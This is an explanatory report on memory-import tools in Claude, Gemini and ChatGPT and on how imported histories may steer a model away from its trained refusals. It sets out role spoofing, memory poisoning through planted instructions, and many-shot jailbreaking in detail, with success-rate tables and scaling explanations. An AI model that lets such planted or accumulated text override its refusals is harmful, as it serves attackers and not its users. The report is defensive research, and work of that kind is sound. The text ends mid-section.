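# Imported memory files and how they can steer an AI model away from its trained behavior

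## What an imported memory file is and how it reaches the model

An imported memory file is text that a person takes from one AI assistant and gives to another, so that the new assistant starts with some knowledge of that person. It can be a list of short notes about the person, an archive of whole conversations, or a description of a character the assistant should play. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, now offer tools for moving this text. Both companies aim the tools at people who have spent months or years with a rival such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and don't want to tell a new assistant about themselves from scratch.

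Most of the contents of an imported memory file are mundane, such as the user's job title or a dislike of long answers. The file still raises a safety question because a language model's behavior depends on both its training and the text in its context. An imported file adds a good deal of text that persists across conversations, and some of it can conflict with what the developers trained the model to do.

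### Weights, context and roles

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all run on large language models, programs that write a reply by predicting text piece by piece. Training determines the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and with them its trained dispositions, which are tendencies such as speaking as a helpful assistant or refusing requests for dangerous information. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats the helpful assistant as a model's default persona, but the same model can play many other characters.

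The weights are the same for every user, but the context window differs. This is all the text the model can take into account when it writes a reply. It usually starts with a system prompt, a block of instructions from the company or developer running the assistant, followed by the conversation so far. Models also pick up patterns from this text without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a model is given five film reviews, each followed by a one-word verdict, and then a sixth review alone, it will most likely answer with one word. Each example is called a "shot", and many-shot jailbreaking means filling the window with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests so that the model complies too.

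A commercial assistant's "memory" is usually separate from the model's weights. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes three places for information: the weights, which hold general knowledge and tendencies; the current context; and external memory, which can hold the history of one particular agent. Software stores a note, such as the user's name, and copies it into the context window. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes an example of a prompt for the memory system Mem0. The prompt has general instructions, followed by a heading for retrieved memories and a slot that the software fills with notes. Under those instructions, the model should draw on the notes naturally and avoid listing them. This makes conversation smoother, but a reader may find no sign in the reply that a stored note shaped it.

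A model can give the same sentence very different weight depending on where the software puts it in the context window. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how a model receives everything as one stream of text, with special tags marking the roles: system, user, assistant, and tool (the label for material such as web pages that the assistant has fetched). System instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. The assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue.

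But Ye and colleagues found that in practice, models identify who is speaking largely by the style of the text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Then they ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the classifier identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, which labeled every word as the user's.

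*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction in other terms. A model can track roles by structure, using the tokens around a message, or by content, using its style and meaning. Judging by content, a short instruction is probably from a user, and a block of machine-readable data is probably from a tool. Only a structural mechanism that relies strictly on the special tokens is correct. The models in the study did not work this way, and fake content combined with fake structure generally fooled them.

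This matters for imported files because a chat archive is full of text that sounds like an assistant. Even if a service labeled the whole archive as data from the user, the model might still treat the old assistant's replies as something close to its own. A conversation about gardening isn't enough evidence to conclude that it would, but it is a reason to check exactly what an import contains and to whom each part is attributed.

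### Importing into Claude

Claude's memory import feature is mostly a prompt. The developer Willison (2026) described it this way and recorded the prompt's text on March 1, 2026. Anthropic's current help page, *Import and export your memory from Claude*, lists the steps.

The user pastes Anthropic's prompt into a chat with the old assistant to request every stored memory, plus anything the assistant has learned about them from past conversations. The prompt lists what to include, starting with how the user wants the assistant to respond, including any "always" and "never" rules. Next are personal details (name, location, job, family, interests), projects and goals, tools and programming languages, and preferences or corrections the user has made to the assistant's behavior. The old assistant should keep the user's own words where possible, date each entry if it can, and include everything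 without summarizing. It should then confirm whether the list is complete. A user who wants to keep something private can edit the prompt first.

That last request for confirmation is sensible because the old assistant writes its answer on demand instead of copying it from a database, so the answer can have gaps or mistakes.

The user then pastes the result into a text box in Claude's settings and presses a button. Claude extracts what it identifies as the key information and stores it as separate memory entries, which the user can review. Another button opens a new chat in which the user asks Claude what it has learned. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate the imported memories.

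Anthropic says Claude's memory focuses on work, so personal details unrelated to work may not survive the import. It is hard to tell how strictly this still holds, because Anthropic's more general help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, now lists the people and places in a user's life among the things Claude remembers. According to the same page, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns this on. It never stores certain other items, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even on request. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds anything that breaks the company's usage policy to the items Claude never stores. Anthropic presents these as rules for memory in general, so they should cover imported entries too.

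The result is a set of short topic files that the user can read, edit or delete. By then, the old assistant and then Claude have rewritten the material, so a long run of example conversations would have little chance of surviving as examples. A standing instruction has a better chance, because Anthropic's own prompt lists instructions first and specifies that they be given word for word.

### Importing into Gemini

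Google launched its version on March 26, 2026 (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). It offers two ways to import, which transfer very different things.

The first resembles Claude's. The user copies a prompt from Gemini, runs it in the old assistant and pastes back the answer. Anthropic's prompt forbids summarizing, but Google's, in the version that 9to5Google published, instructs the old assistant to go through past conversations and sum up what it knows. More of the old assistant's judgment and phrasing will therefore end up in the result. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* reports that pressing "Add memory" opens a new Gemini chat with the pasted text in a message, and that Gemini replies that it has saved the information. The imported text therefore first appears as part of an ordinary conversation. Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* also invites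 people to paste their custom instructions into Gemini's memory settings.

The second route imports whole conversations. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their chat history, and Gemini accepts the download as a ZIP archive. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* limits uploads to 5 GB per file and five files a day, and warns that processing can take up to a day. The old chats then appear in Gemini's menu with a special icon. The user can search them, delete them one at a time or in batches, and continue them with Gemini. Uploading a newer archive adds the new chats and overwrites the earlier copies.

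Google's import includes only text, not project files or the images and files that the old app generated. The main difference from Claude's import is that this text includes both sides of the conversation. Everything the old assistant said is copied unchanged, including its tone, its mistakes and whatever it agreed to do.

Google saves imported and continued chats in the user's account activity and uses that data to improve its services, including by training models. Text that enters as context today could in principle leave some trace in the weights of a later model, though the effect would be much slower and more diluted than that of text in the context window.

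The import tools have become available in more regions since their launch. Sanglaji listed business, enterprise and under-18 accounts as unsupported, and the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland as not yet covered. An April 2026 version of Google's help page has the same regional exclusions, but they are out of date for the UK and the EEA. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced both import routes there, and PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* dates the start of that rollout to April 29, 2026. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported the tools' arrival in Europe, and Particle News' *Google rolls out Gemini memories in Germany and the EEA* specified the EEA. It is still unclear whether Swiss users have them. Users must be adults with a personal Google account and have Gemini's personalization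 switched on. Google promoted the feature again on November 19, 2026, in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini*.

### What ChatGPT's memory draws on

OpenAI documents no comparable import tool for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory draws on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, with some variation by plan and region. A person switching from another service can get much the same effect as an import by pasting an old summary into a chat and asking ChatGPT to remember it, or by adding it to the custom instructions.

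ChatGPT's way of forming memories has also changed, which affects what people export from it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes the history. Saved memories arrived in April 2024 as a list of notes, which ChatGPT mostly wrote when given a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that automatically curates memories from many past chats. The 2026 version builds the whole memory system on that process and revises old notes as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. Users see a summary page, but OpenAI cautions that it is a high-level view and can leave out things that memory still uses.

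So when a person asks ChatGPT for "every memory" in late 2026, there may no longer be a neat list to return, and the answer will be a model's summary of an existing summary.

### Three forms of file

An imported file usually takes one of three forms. An entry list is a set of short statements about the user or about how the assistant should behave. Raw history is the full text of past conversations. A persona file describes a character for the assistant to take on, with a name, a way of speaking and perhaps a shared past with the user.

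The last of these is common among people who have a friendship or romance with an AI companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a 2026 study of how such relationships end, found that users think of the companion as separate from the underlying model and company, and so as something they can move. The users it describes carry over summarized character descriptions, exported chat logs, personality prompts and snapshots of memory. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined a Reddit community where some users found their companions unrecognizable, and wrote of grief, after OpenAI moved them from its GPT-4o model to GPT-5. Some tried to preserve a character by setting up a custom version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and style.

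| Form | What survives import | When it enters the context window | Whose words it appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry list | Facts and standing instructions, often reworded; Claude may drop personal details | At the start of a chat, or when the software judges an entry relevant | The assistant's own notes about the user |
| Raw history | In Gemini, the text of both sides, without images or files; Claude's import tool takes pasted text and no archives | When the user continues an old chat, or when a search brings up part of one | The user and the assistant, turn by turn |
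| Persona file | Most of it, if the user places it in custom instructions; perhaps only fragments, if the service breaks it into entries | From the first message of every chat, if it sits in standing instructions | The user, giving directions to the assistant |

Timing varies more than the timing column shows. Some text is always present. For example, an agent prompt printed in *AUGUSTUS* (2025) keeps a "core memory" in the system instructions, with one block for facts about the user and another for the agent's persona, and the agent can edit both. The software fetches other text only when it seems useful. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, not on every turn. Claude can search a paying user's past chats, and Anthropic says these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls. If the results come back under the tool label, their role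 is officially the one with the least authority.

Raw history is the exception, because an archive near Google's size limit can hold far more text than fits in a context window. But when a user reopens one long conversation and continues it, the model needs the earlier turns, which may fill a large part of the window. Google doesn't explain whether the old assistant's replies then go under the assistant tag, as though Gemini had written them, or under some other label. The gardening experiment gives reason to question how much the label would help.

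Most memories in an entry list are saved on the assistant's initiative, without an explicit request from the user. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it. In only 84 cases, about 4%, had the user's message contained an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own initiative, though that figure may be a little high because the method would miss a request phrased in an unexpected way. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined a larger sample of 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in 0.6% of them.

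Both analyses also describe what the entries contain. Garimella classed about 65% as no more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of their entries, and psychological information about the user, such as fears, wishes, plans or beliefs, in 52%. They judged that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had said. Language models did much of the labelling in both analyses. In the one spot check that Dash and colleagues report, which covered the legal categories, average agreement between the model and the human annotators was 74%. The exact percentages are therefore approximate, though the broad picture is probably right.

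An entry list is largely one AI system's account of a person, in that system's words, which a second system reads as background. The user may never have seen some of it. An export of raw history keeps the user's words separate from the AI system's. Dash and colleagues describe ChatGPT's export as containing the user's inputs, ChatGPT's responses, and metadata such as the time of each message and the model used. Turning a conversation into entries can discard most of this information, including the provenance of each statement, which is the record of where it came from and who wrote it.

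### Three ways a file can cause trouble

The same text in a memory file can be a problem for different reasons depending on who put it there and why, so it helps to distinguish three cases.

In the first, the user imports a file to weaken the model's refusals. The documented import flows don't make this especially hard to attempt. Gemini's tool has no direct connection to other chatbots, as Android Authority points out, and Claude's import also runs through the user's clipboard, so the receiving service gets text that the user says came from another assistant. For a single conversation, the user could paste the same text straight into the chat. An import may add persistence, since a saved instruction applies again in every later chat. It may also give the text more influence, if the service places memory somewhere the model trusts more than an ordinary message. However, extraction into short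 entries can remove the material the user was counting on.

The second case has no attacker. Someone imports an honest file, and it changes the new assistant's behavior in ways nobody intended. This will be by far the most common case, because people have ordinary reasons to move their context and European law gives them a right to data portability. The file may include instructions that made sense as corrections to the old assistant's habits but make less sense for a model that never had them. It may also include true facts about a person's health or state of mind that change how the new model interprets a later request. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* makes the general point that a new model may use the same external memory differently.

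Evidence on how well memories transfer between models is mixed, even when safety is not at issue. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) cites one earlier project in which simply sharing memories between agents could lower their performance, and another in which it made little overall difference whether GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro built the memories used by two smaller models. These results concern how well models complete tasks, and a memory that does well on that measure could still change what the model is willing to do.

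In the third case, the user is honest but the file contains someone else's text. People often paste emails and web pages into their chats, and ChatGPT's memory can draw directly on a connected Gmail account, where strangers write much of the content. If a stranger plants a false fact or a hostile instruction that ends up in stored memory, this is called memory poisoning, and an export could carry it into the next assistant. Memories can also simply mention other people. Garimella found identifying details about someone other than the user, such as children's names or a spouse's employer, in 5.8% of memories. This is a privacy problem for those people but gives them no influence over the assistant.

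The three cases call for different responses, so they shouldn't be grouped together as "malicious files". Asking users to review entries before saving them could help someone who would want to find an instruction planted by a stranger. It does not stop a user who wrote the instruction on purpose. The honest user may read every entry, find that they are all true, and approve them.

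## How many examples in the context can override refusals

Many-shot jailbreaking is probably the best-measured way for text in the context window to undo a trained disposition. Researchers have tracked the effect from one example to several hundred, fitted equations to it, and offered two main explanations.

This effect matters for imported files because raw chat history has the same format as the attack. The assistant in an ordinary chat archive mostly did nothing wrong, whereas every example in the experiments contains a bad answer, so the experiments show the effect at full strength.

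### The 2024 experiments

Researchers had already tried the attack with a handful of examples, but using hundreds became practical only once context windows grew. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the main study, describes windows of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the start of 2023. By April 2024, some windows held a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

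In that study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested five models: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. A separate model without safety training wrote the harmful examples. The researchers shuffled them, formatted them as a conversation, added the real request at the end and sent everything as one message. The model being tested had therefore written none of the replies attributed to "the assistant". The researchers had to use the developers' programming interfaces (APIs) because apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented chat history.

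The researchers ran three kinds of test. The first used requests that break AI companies' usage rules, in four categories. The second used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, placed after examples in which the assistant had given the psychopath's answer. The third used harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, placed after examples in which the assistant had replied with insults.

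On the rule-breaking requests, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer) rose like this for Claude 2.0:

| Examples in context | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
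| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues sum up their results by saying that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. That is a fair but rough description of the trend, because the number of examples needed depends heavily on the behavior. At 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to about 60% of the violent or hateful requests. But it insulted users more than half the time after only about 8 examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, all five models gave the malign answer nearly every time once they had seen about 128 examples.

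The rates on rule-breaking requests also showed no sign of leveling off, even when the examples ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

The judge behind these numbers was itself a language model, Claude 2.0, guided by about a dozen hand-labeled examples. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. The study gives no error bars, and outsiders can't rerun most of it because the models and data belong to Anthropic. The attack also worked when a separate part of the team, using its own code, tried it on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier method in HarmBench's original tests of Claude 2.0. Later studies, including *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), found the same pattern in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

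### New topics and unfamiliar labels

Harmful examples can also override refusals on subjects they don't cover, which makes them much more worrying. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for deceptive content after showing it examples on other subjects. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception. For requests in most of the other categories, examples from elsewhere did worse than matching ones, though the success rate still rose as their number grew.

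The researchers attribute this to the diversity of the examples. They don't spell out a mechanism, but a natural explanation is that a hundred discriminatory answers fit both an assistant that will answer anything and one with a particular prejudice that might still refuse to help with a scam. Mixed examples rule out the narrower reading, leaving a general habit of complying that extends to topics the examples never touched. If this is right, a file in which an old assistant broke one rule in the same way fifty times should generalize less than a file in which it broke many rules.

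The standard attack labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's. The researchers tried swapping the two labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". All three changes shifted the starting point of the curve, if anything in the attack's favor, but hardly changed the rate at which further examples added to the effect. The researchers guess that the starting point shifted because safety training mostly used the standard labels, so unusual ones fall partly outside what it covered.

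To find out why the rate stayed the same, the team compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) at the user and assistant labels in 1,000 ordinary conversations. They took the average difference as a "user-to-assistant" direction. Then they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few turns, the activations at those words came to line up with the correct speaker, even when a conversation began with the assistant's turn, which the model would not normally see. So a model apparently identifies the speakers within a few turns, then learns from the examples as usual.

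The labels made little difference, as in Ye and colleagues' gardening conversation. Relabeling imported chats is therefore unlikely to stop a model from learning from them.

### The power law

A success rate is a blunt instrument at the low end. If an attack works one time in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred requests will most likely record zero, and it will record zero again if the odds improve tenfold. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful reply, whether or not it would actually have given one. Those probabilities followed a simple equation:

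−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

- P is the probability of one particular harmful reply, given the n examples that come before it.
- log is the natural logarithm. The log of a probability is negative, and the minus sign makes the result positive. A smaller value means that the harmful reply is more likely.
- E means an average over many requests and sets of examples.
- n is the number of examples.
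- C sets the starting level. With a single example, the right-hand side is just C + K.
- α (alpha) sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate.
- K is the floor that the value approaches with unlimited examples. If K is above zero, the harmful reply never becomes certain.

This equation is a power law because n is raised to a fixed power. When K is zero, its plot on logarithmic scales is a straight line with slope −α and a height set by C. Changing the labels moved the line up or down but did not change its slope.

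If, for illustration, C = 10, α = 0.4 and K = 0, then with 5 examples the right-hand side is 10 × 5^(−0.4), or about 5.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5%. With 256 examples it is about 1.09, which corresponds to about 34%. The probability rises smoothly between the two, with no threshold at which the model changes from "resistant" to "broken".

If extra safety training doubles C from 10 to 20, an attacker needs 2^(1/0.4) times as many examples, or about 5.7 times as many, to reach the same probability, so 256 becomes roughly 1,450. That many won't fit in a context window that holds 500 examples, but they fit easily in one that holds 5,000. Raising α reduces the number of examples an attacker needs. With C at 10 and α at 0.5, 256 examples give a probability of about 54%, which would take 1,024 examples at α = 0.4. The researchers therefore cared a lot about the exponent,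 and were disappointed that the safety training they tried raised C without lowering α.

The equation averages logarithms, and converting an average logarithm back to a probability gives a geometric average, which low values pull down sharply. If a model has a 90% chance of giving a harmful reply to one request and a 0.1% chance for another, the ordinary average is about 45%, but the geometric average is 3%. The 34% in the example is also a geometric average, so the ordinary average could be much higher.

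P is also the probability of one exact reply. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, where the reply is a single word. But a page of harmful advice can be worded in countless ways, so the chance of any exact wording is minute. On the rule-breaking requests, the measured values reach several hundred, which corresponds to probabilities with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point, even though the model was by then giving some harmful answer to a large share of the requests. The equation therefore can't be converted directly into an attack success rate, although it describes the trend well.

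The equation also fails when there are no examples (n = 0), where it gives a harmful reply zero probability. The study's appendix offers a "bounded" version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, in which the constant n_c keeps the value finite at n = 0. This version fits better when there are few examples, though the researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because it has one more adjustable constant.

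The model that Claude 2.0 was built on also improved along similar power laws on six ordinary question-answering tests as it was given more harmless examples. The attack seems to rely on ordinary in-context learning, which makes it hard to remove the attack without damaging that learning.

Larger models generally learn better from examples, and they were also easier to attack this way. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had higher values of α and needed fewer examples. Anthropic called this particularly concerning because larger models are potentially the most harmful. On tests of truthfulness and school mathematics, however, a single exponent fitted all sizes in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The larger models in that family started from a better level but gained from examples at the same rate as the smaller ones.

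### Examples as evidence about who is speaking

One explanation is that the model infers from the context which character it is playing. Safety training makes the careful assistant by far the most likely character, but each harmful answer in the context is evidence for a different one. With enough of these answers, the model switches to that other character.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the prior odds by how many times as likely the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Suppose the odds that a compliant character is speaking start at 1 to 1,000, and each example is 1.1 times as likely to come from that character as from the careful assistant. One example barely changes the odds, but about 73 examples make them even, because 1.1 to the 73rd power is a little over 1,000.

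Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem before anyone had measured the many-shot effect. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where the bad part has a small starting weight w. They assume that the two parts stay distinguishable, meaning that each sentence of bad behavior adds at least β evidence on average. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of length (1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) that brings the model within ε of the bad part's behavior.

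The break-even point grows with the logarithm of how rare the bad part is. In the example above, making the bad part a thousand times rarer, from starting odds of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, raises the break-even point from 73 examples to just 145. Unless it reduces w to exactly zero, this kind of training only increases the number of examples needed to break even.

They also prove a version for live conversations, where the model writes its own replies. Well-behaved replies then count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them. That would help explain why an invented transcript is so effective, since it leaves out the refusals that a real conversation would contain. By the same logic, the old assistant's refusals in an imported archive should make the new assistant harder to steer away from its trained behavior.

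The experiments in the same paper give indirect support. Nobody can extract the "bad part" of a real model, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly as a stand-in. They then fed text from the copy to the ordinary chat model, whose agreeableness converged on the copy's after about three sentences. That is far less text than the hundreds of examples in the 2024 study, but agreeableness is a much weaker disposition than refusing to help with violence.

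The plain Bayesian account does not give the power law. It gives an S-shaped curve, in which the probability of compliance stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, and then levels off near certainty. The next table compares the two sets of invented numbers, assuming that the compliant character always complies.

| Examples | Power law (C = 10, α = 0.4, K = 0) | Bayes (odds 1 to 1,000, factor 1.1) |
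|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 32 | 8% | 2% |
| 64 | 15% | 31% |
| 128 | 24% | 99.5% |
| 256 | 34% | over 99.99% |

The Bayesian column goes from about 9% to 91% between 48 and 97 examples. Claude 2.0 changed much more gradually. On deceptive requests, it went from 6% to 73% as the number of examples rose nearly thirteenfold, from 16 to 205. Averaging may explain part of the difference, though this is unconfirmed. If each request has its own switching point and these points are far apart, the average over all requests will rise gradually even if each curve is steep.

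Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian curve with the power law. They derived an equation from Bayes' rule, added an adjustable factor for how much each example counts, and fitted it to seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, against 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences between the curves they tried were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve did better on small models they had trained themselves, when they fitted it to the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest (an error of 0.049 against 0.062). They say this doesn't prove that language models are Bayesian learners, since equations with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

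They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. In the fitted equation, this training lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but with enough examples the model still reached the same probability of harmful behavior as before the training. This matches the 2024 study, which used a different method and found that C rose while α stayed the same.

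A later version of the account matches the gradual rise more closely. The plain calculation gives the hundredth example as much weight as the first, which seems unlikely to be right because the hundredth harmful answer looks a lot like the previous ninety-nine. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) let the total evidence from n examples grow as n^(1−α) instead of n, so each new example adds less. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

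They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as one of five personas, including a psychopath and a narcissist. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. This version includes a power of n, which the researchers added to fit the data and which doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone. The power appears in the evidence rather than in the average log-probability, so the result is a stretched S-curve and not quite the 2024 equation.

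In the same experiment, researchers also added a fixed vector to the model's activations to push it toward or away from a persona. The effect was like changing the prior odds. The whole curve shifted, so it took fewer or more examples to make the model switch. The model's belief about who is speaking, if "belief" is the right word, seems to correspond to something researchers can locate and change inside the model.

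### Examples as temporary training

The other explanation compares the effect of those activations to fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples and so changing its weights. Developers can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a modest number of examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that reading harmful examples has a similar effect for the length of one reply. The weights don't change, but the model computes roughly what it would have computed after training on the same examples.

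For their main evidence, they placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples in front of the same harmful request and recorded the activations at the request's last token. They then reduced the activations to two dimensions, chosen to capture the main differences between ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the request sat among the harmful prompts. It moved progressively closer to the harmless prompts as examples were added, and sat among them with 16. Both models in this test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, showed the same drift.

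The drift occurred even though the wording of the request never changed, but it can't fully explain why the attack works. The Qwen model's activations had fully crossed to the harmless side by 16 examples, yet its attack success rate at 32 examples was only 22%. The comparison isn't exact, because the map follows one request and the rate covers many. Still, looking harmless on the map is evidently not enough to get an answer most of the time.

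The mathematical argument has three steps, and they aren't equally strong:

1. Earlier work showed that the effect of context on part of a transformer (the type of network behind these models) can be rewritten as a small change to that part's weights. So it makes sense to speak of context as a temporary change of weights.
2. Chen and colleagues then write the activation with N examples in the context as the activation the model would have after one training step on those examples. This is the crucial step, and it is closer to an assumption than a derivation. Step 1 establishes that some change of weights would mimic the context, and leaves open whether it is the change that training would make.
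3. They treat the change as small and keep only the first term of the resulting series, which gives a simple sum of pushes, one per example. The approximation is good for small changes. A shift that turns a refusal into compliance may not be small.

Another problem with the formula in step 3 is that it divides the sum of the pushes by N, which gives their average. If every example pushes the activations in the same direction by the same amount, the average of 16 pushes is no bigger than a single push, so adding examples shouldn't make the request drift further. The formula can explain the direction of the drift but doesn't by itself explain why more examples have more effect, which was the question. The paper's main text refers to a proof, but its limitations section calls the analysis an approximation that misses some details of the architecture and of how models are aligned.

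This account predicts that harmful examples move the activations in the same direction as real fine-tuning on those examples. Testing this requires a fine-tuned model for comparison, which the drift measurement doesn't include. The account also predicts that examples of refusal counteract the harmful ones. There is some support for this, because a single refusal at the very end of the context sharply reduced success rates. A Bayesian would also expect a reduction, although one refusal would have to outweigh dozens of harmful answers.

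The fine-tuning account doesn't produce the power law either. The closest thing to a derivation is a toy model in the appendix of Anil and colleagues' 2024 study, in which a network condenses each example into a summary, averages the summaries, and uses the average to answer the final question. The average is noisy with few examples, but as the number of examples n grows, the noise cancels out and the gap between the success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A marker at the start of the text has a similar effect if it draws some of the network's attention, because its share of attention shrinks as examples are added.

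So simple averaging is enough to produce a power law, without any beliefs or training steps. But the toy model doesn't reproduce the measured exponents. Its exponent is normally 1, whatever the size of the network, while the exponents measured on the Claude 2.0 family grew with model size.

The Bayesian account is the better tested of the two, since its equations have predicted held-out data. The two accounts may be compatible, because the Bayesian one describes a model's overall behavior and the other tries to describe the computation that produces it. The steering experiment suggests that a shift in activations and a shift in odds can be the same event.

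### Rates on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are out of date, but Chen and colleagues measured several later ones without added defenses, using between 32 and 256 examples. Small open models were still easy to attack. The attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, and the rate for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 22% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. Larger commercial-grade models did much better, with rates of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples.

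GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also at about 10%. It is unclear how many examples were used for those two figures, because their table is labeled as 32 examples, but some of its other entries match the text's results for 64 and 256.

The effect on Llama peaked at 64 examples, although under a power law it should have kept growing. One possible explanation is that small models get worse at using very long contexts. Arora and colleagues saw many models degrade near the end of their context windows, so they excluded the last 10% of each window.

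The 10% to 12% is only loosely comparable to the 31% that Claude 2.0 scored on HarmBench, because the studies used different examples and different automated judges. The newer curves also begin at 32 examples, so they don't show how many of the same requests would have succeeded with no examples. The newer models probably resist repetition better than their predecessors did, but their rates still rise slowly as examples are added.

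A model that resists many-shot prompts can still be vulnerable to an attack that escalates gradually over several turns. On HarmBench, many-shot prompts succeeded against GPT-4o about 10% of the time, while gradual escalation succeeded 46% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10.5% and 57%. A chat archive can contain gradual escalation as easily as repeated examples.

There is little evidence for more recent models. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), prompts with 256 harmful examples never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because the API's safety filters blocked them before the model could answer. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused. Such filters would protect a user's imported history only if the service also ran them on imported text.

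Broader tests suggest that resistance now varies a great deal between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as prompts that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and numerous ones for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tested general jailbreaks rather than many-shot prompts, so the results don't show how any of the four models would respond to a few hundred bad examples. Still, a result for one company's assistant may not hold for another's, which matters here because people import memory files when they move between companies' assistants.

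## What an ordinary long history does, and how far the many-shot results apply

A person who switches assistants is far more likely to import chats about recipes, spreadsheets and cover letters than hundreds of harmful answers. But an ordinary chat history can be very long, and some experiments suggest that long contexts weaken refusals even when nothing in them is harmful. If that is right, the problem extends well beyond the few people whose histories contain harmful material.

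### What length does by itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on this question in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025). They filled the context with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of text and then made a harmful request. Their main tests covered six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They used 50 requests that models had refused without the filler, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

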